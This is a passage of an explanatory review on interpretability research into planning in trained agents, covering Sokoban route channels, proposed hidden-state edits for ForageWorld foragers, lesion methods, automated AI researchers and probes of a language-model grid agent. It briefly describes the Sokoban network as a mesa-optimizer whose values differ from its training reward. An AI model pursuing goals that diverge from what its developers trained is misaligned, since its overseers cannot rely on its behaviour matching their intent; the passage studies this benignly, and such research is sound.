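The researchers also tested a prediction based on this description. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its long routes faded on larger ones. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 stabilised longer paths, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level.

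Path channels also behave somewhat like a value function, because targets raise the activity of routes that reach them and obstacles lower it. But they don't account for the length of the route, even though every step reduced the reward in training. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because that one connects first, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer one. They present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. They present the missing step penalty as a harmless case in which such a system's values differ from its training reward.

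This is better evidence of evaluation than watching arrows change, because it identifies the connections that extend and prune routes. The account is partial because the researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels and examined only one network in detail, although they found the main mechanisms in four others.

### The three conditions in ForageWorld

The Sokoban results show that a model-free agent can plan. This makes it more plausible that a ForageWorld agent plans, but the two cases differ. The DRC observes the whole board, its moves have local effects, and it has a place to store facts about each square. A ForageWorld agent observes only its surroundings, and its hidden state has no spatial layout. It can also recover from most mistakes by walking back, so it gains less from planning a route in advance.

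Its agents do not yet clearly meet any of the three conditions. For the first condition, decoders predict future position better than a baseline, but that baseline ignores the agent's current position, so the decoders may not be reading a plan. For the second, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no sign that the network compares alternatives. In their model of patch choices, a patch's history predicts whether the agent returns, but an agent could produce this pattern by remembering one good patch and replacing it whenever it finds a better one.

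The ForageWorld paper reports no edits to the agents' hidden state. It does include agents trained without recurrence and without the position loss, but such agents learn differently from the start, so any change in behaviour cannot be traced to a particular plan. The memory transplant between blind navigators came closer to a causal test, but it moved the entire memory and so did not isolate a plan within it. "Planning-like", the phrase the ForageWorld paper often uses, fits this evidence better than "planning".

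### Redirecting a forager

An experiment on the third condition would start with an agent that has just left one patch and is on its way to patch B. It has also visited patch C, and both B and C are out of view. The researchers would train a linear decoder on the hidden state to predict the coordinates of the next patch where the agent eats, and test it in new arenas. If it beat a decoder given only the agent's position, heading and observation, they could edit the hidden state so that the decoded destination moved from B to C, then count how often the agent reached C first.

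The edit must not change the agent's estimate of its own position. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0), B is at (30, 0) and C is at (0, 30). If an edit made the agent behave as though it were at (30, −30), it would try to reach B by walking 30 cells straight up, and would arrive at C instead. Because the agent's current position and destination are correlated, a simple destination edit could easily cause this by accident.

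Let $D$ be the 2 × 512 matrix that decodes the destination, $P$ the matrix that decodes present position, and $M$ the two stacked together. With B at $d_B$ and C at $d_C$, the smallest edit that moves the decoded destination from B to C and keeps the decoded position fixed is

$$\delta = M^\top (M M^\top)^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} d_C - d_B \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

provided that the four rows of $M$ are independent. Adding a fraction of $\delta$ may work better than adding all of it, since a large edit can push the network into states it never normally enters. Bush and colleagues found that edits which were too weak or too strong both failed more often.

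The control would be random edits of the same length. A random direction in 512 dimensions may affect units that rarely vary, which would make the control too easy to beat. A fairer control would take differences between pairs of recorded hidden states, remove whatever changes the decoded position or destination, and rescale the rest to the same length. The five random probes in Sokoban varied widely, which suggests using a hundred or more random edits. All runs from one starting moment should use the same random numbers.

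A single edit would also be more informative than one repeated at every step, because repeated edits could steer the agent without changing anything it remembers. If one edit changed where the agent arrived 60 steps later, the network must have kept the new destination in memory. Researchers could also aim the edit at an empty spot where the agent has never found food. An agent that walked there would be following stored coordinates, while one that went to the nearest known patch would probably be choosing among remembered places.

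Even complete success would show only that a stored destination guides the agent. To test whether the agent also evaluates destinations, the researchers could let it see that a wall blocks the way to C before editing its destination to C. Only a planner should give up C before reaching the wall and return to B, much as the Sokoban network drops a blocked route. The researchers could also pause the world and feed the network the same observation several times, as earlier researchers did with DRCs. If the decoded destination moved to a better patch during the pause, and the agent then went there, it would have used the extra computation to improve its choice.

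### What a microprocessor shows about lesions

Interventions can mislead too. The microprocessor test mentioned earlier, from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), used the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built a simulation that records the state of all 3,510 transistors. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from single transistors through adders and registers to the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the right answer. The chip should also be easier to study than a brain, since it has no noise and only one type of transistor.

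One analysis grouped transistors by their connections and found several "types", including one that stores digital state and others that mostly act as inverters. These groups reflect real patterns in the circuit, but they do not explain how it computes.

In their lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each necessary for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that particular games happen to need. Calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be wrong, even though their causal effect on the game is real, and the label would probably not hold if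 a fourth game were tested.

With a lesion, researchers can predict only that the agent's behaviour will be impaired. In the Sokoban experiments, they predicted which route the agent would take after each edit, and most of the edits succeeded, which is much harder to achieve by accident. The proposed ForageWorld edit would also test a specific prediction. Silencing the units that carry a decoded destination would be a weaker test, because an agent can starve for many reasons.

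Jonas and Kording recommend testing analysis methods on complex systems whose workings are already known. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider trained agents well suited to such tests. They reject the idea that these agents are too complex for neuroscience methods, since brains are at least as complex. They argue that the methods have limited value for studying brains if they can't explain an agent even when researchers have a record of its every activation and action.

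This is a fair reply, but the chip was a useful test because its workings were already known, and nobody knows how a ForageWorld agent works. If the methods fail on the agent, they may be poor, or the agent may contain nothing of the kind they were looking for. The Sokoban network is a better test case now that researchers have worked out much of its mechanism from the weights. Neuroscientists could analyse its recorded activity without seeing the weights, then compare their conclusions with the known mechanism.

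### AI agents set to rediscover the Sokoban result

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports a test of this kind, run in October 2026 with AI systems as the investigators. Du and Chung used Station, a simulated research community in which six language-model agents choose questions, run experiments and read one another's papers. The agents received a trained Sokoban player, its environment and the question of whether the player forms internal plans. They had no internet access and did not receive Bush and colleagues' findings, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts.

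Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 parts, or 75.8%. They did best on probing, did less well on how plans develop and on interventions, and missed the two-way search. Other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. According to Du and Chung, these systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which held back everything that followed. The same could happen in ForageWorld if researchers decoded only the agent's position at fixed delays, but the agent stored something else, such as a destination.

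The original paper was public by 2025, so the language models may have been trained on it. Memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the competing systems used some of the same models and did far worse. The study also started from the published experimental set-up, so it doesn't show that planning appears in a new kind of agent. It suggests that automated researchers can already do much of the probing, but that finding effective edits and explaining the mechanism remain harder.

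### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that reads a grid as text, reasons in words and then chooses a move towards a goal square. The grids were fully visible and ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The researchers avoided partly visible grids because language models performed poorly in them, often backtracking for no reason.

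In the initial behavioural tests, the agent's moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves led towards the key. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so measuring only its success rate would have missed this attraction almost entirely.

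The researchers then decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations. A small nonlinear decoder identified about 70% of cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so the agent may have been pursuing its goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

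That figure needs a baseline because two of the four moves are often equally good in open space, so a wrong move can be correct on a wrong map by chance. The researchers could displace the agent and the goal at random by the same distances and count how many of the agent's mistakes would be correct on that map. More of the agent's moves also counted as correct when the researchers accepted several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this would happen with almost any map.

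The researchers also decoded plans of up to ten moves. The best decoder predicted the model's next move 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves correctly was 7.3%, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move. To check whether the decoder was solving the maze itself, the researchers tried decoders with one, two and four layers. The largest did not consistently do best, which is mild evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the maze. A decoder given only the grid would test this more directly.

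Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing them in single layers, at the places where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, so the study does not establish that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

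Failed edits would be easier to interpret in ForageWorld than in a language model. A language model can look back at the original grid, so changing one copy of the map may leave others intact. Once a ForageWorld agent can no longer see a patch, its only record of that patch is in its hidden state. If well-designed edits to the hidden state never changed where the agent went, the agent would probably not be using the decoded destination, although it could still be using one stored in a form that the decoder missed.

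Judging actions against decoded beliefs also works here, and researchers could start with the existing ForageWorld log. Suppose an agent's reported position has drifted four cells to the left of its true position since it last visited a patch. If the agent steers by the reported position, it should aim about four cells to the right of the patch until the patch comes into view. If it aims at the patch despite the drift, it is probably navigating by something else, such as the terrain.
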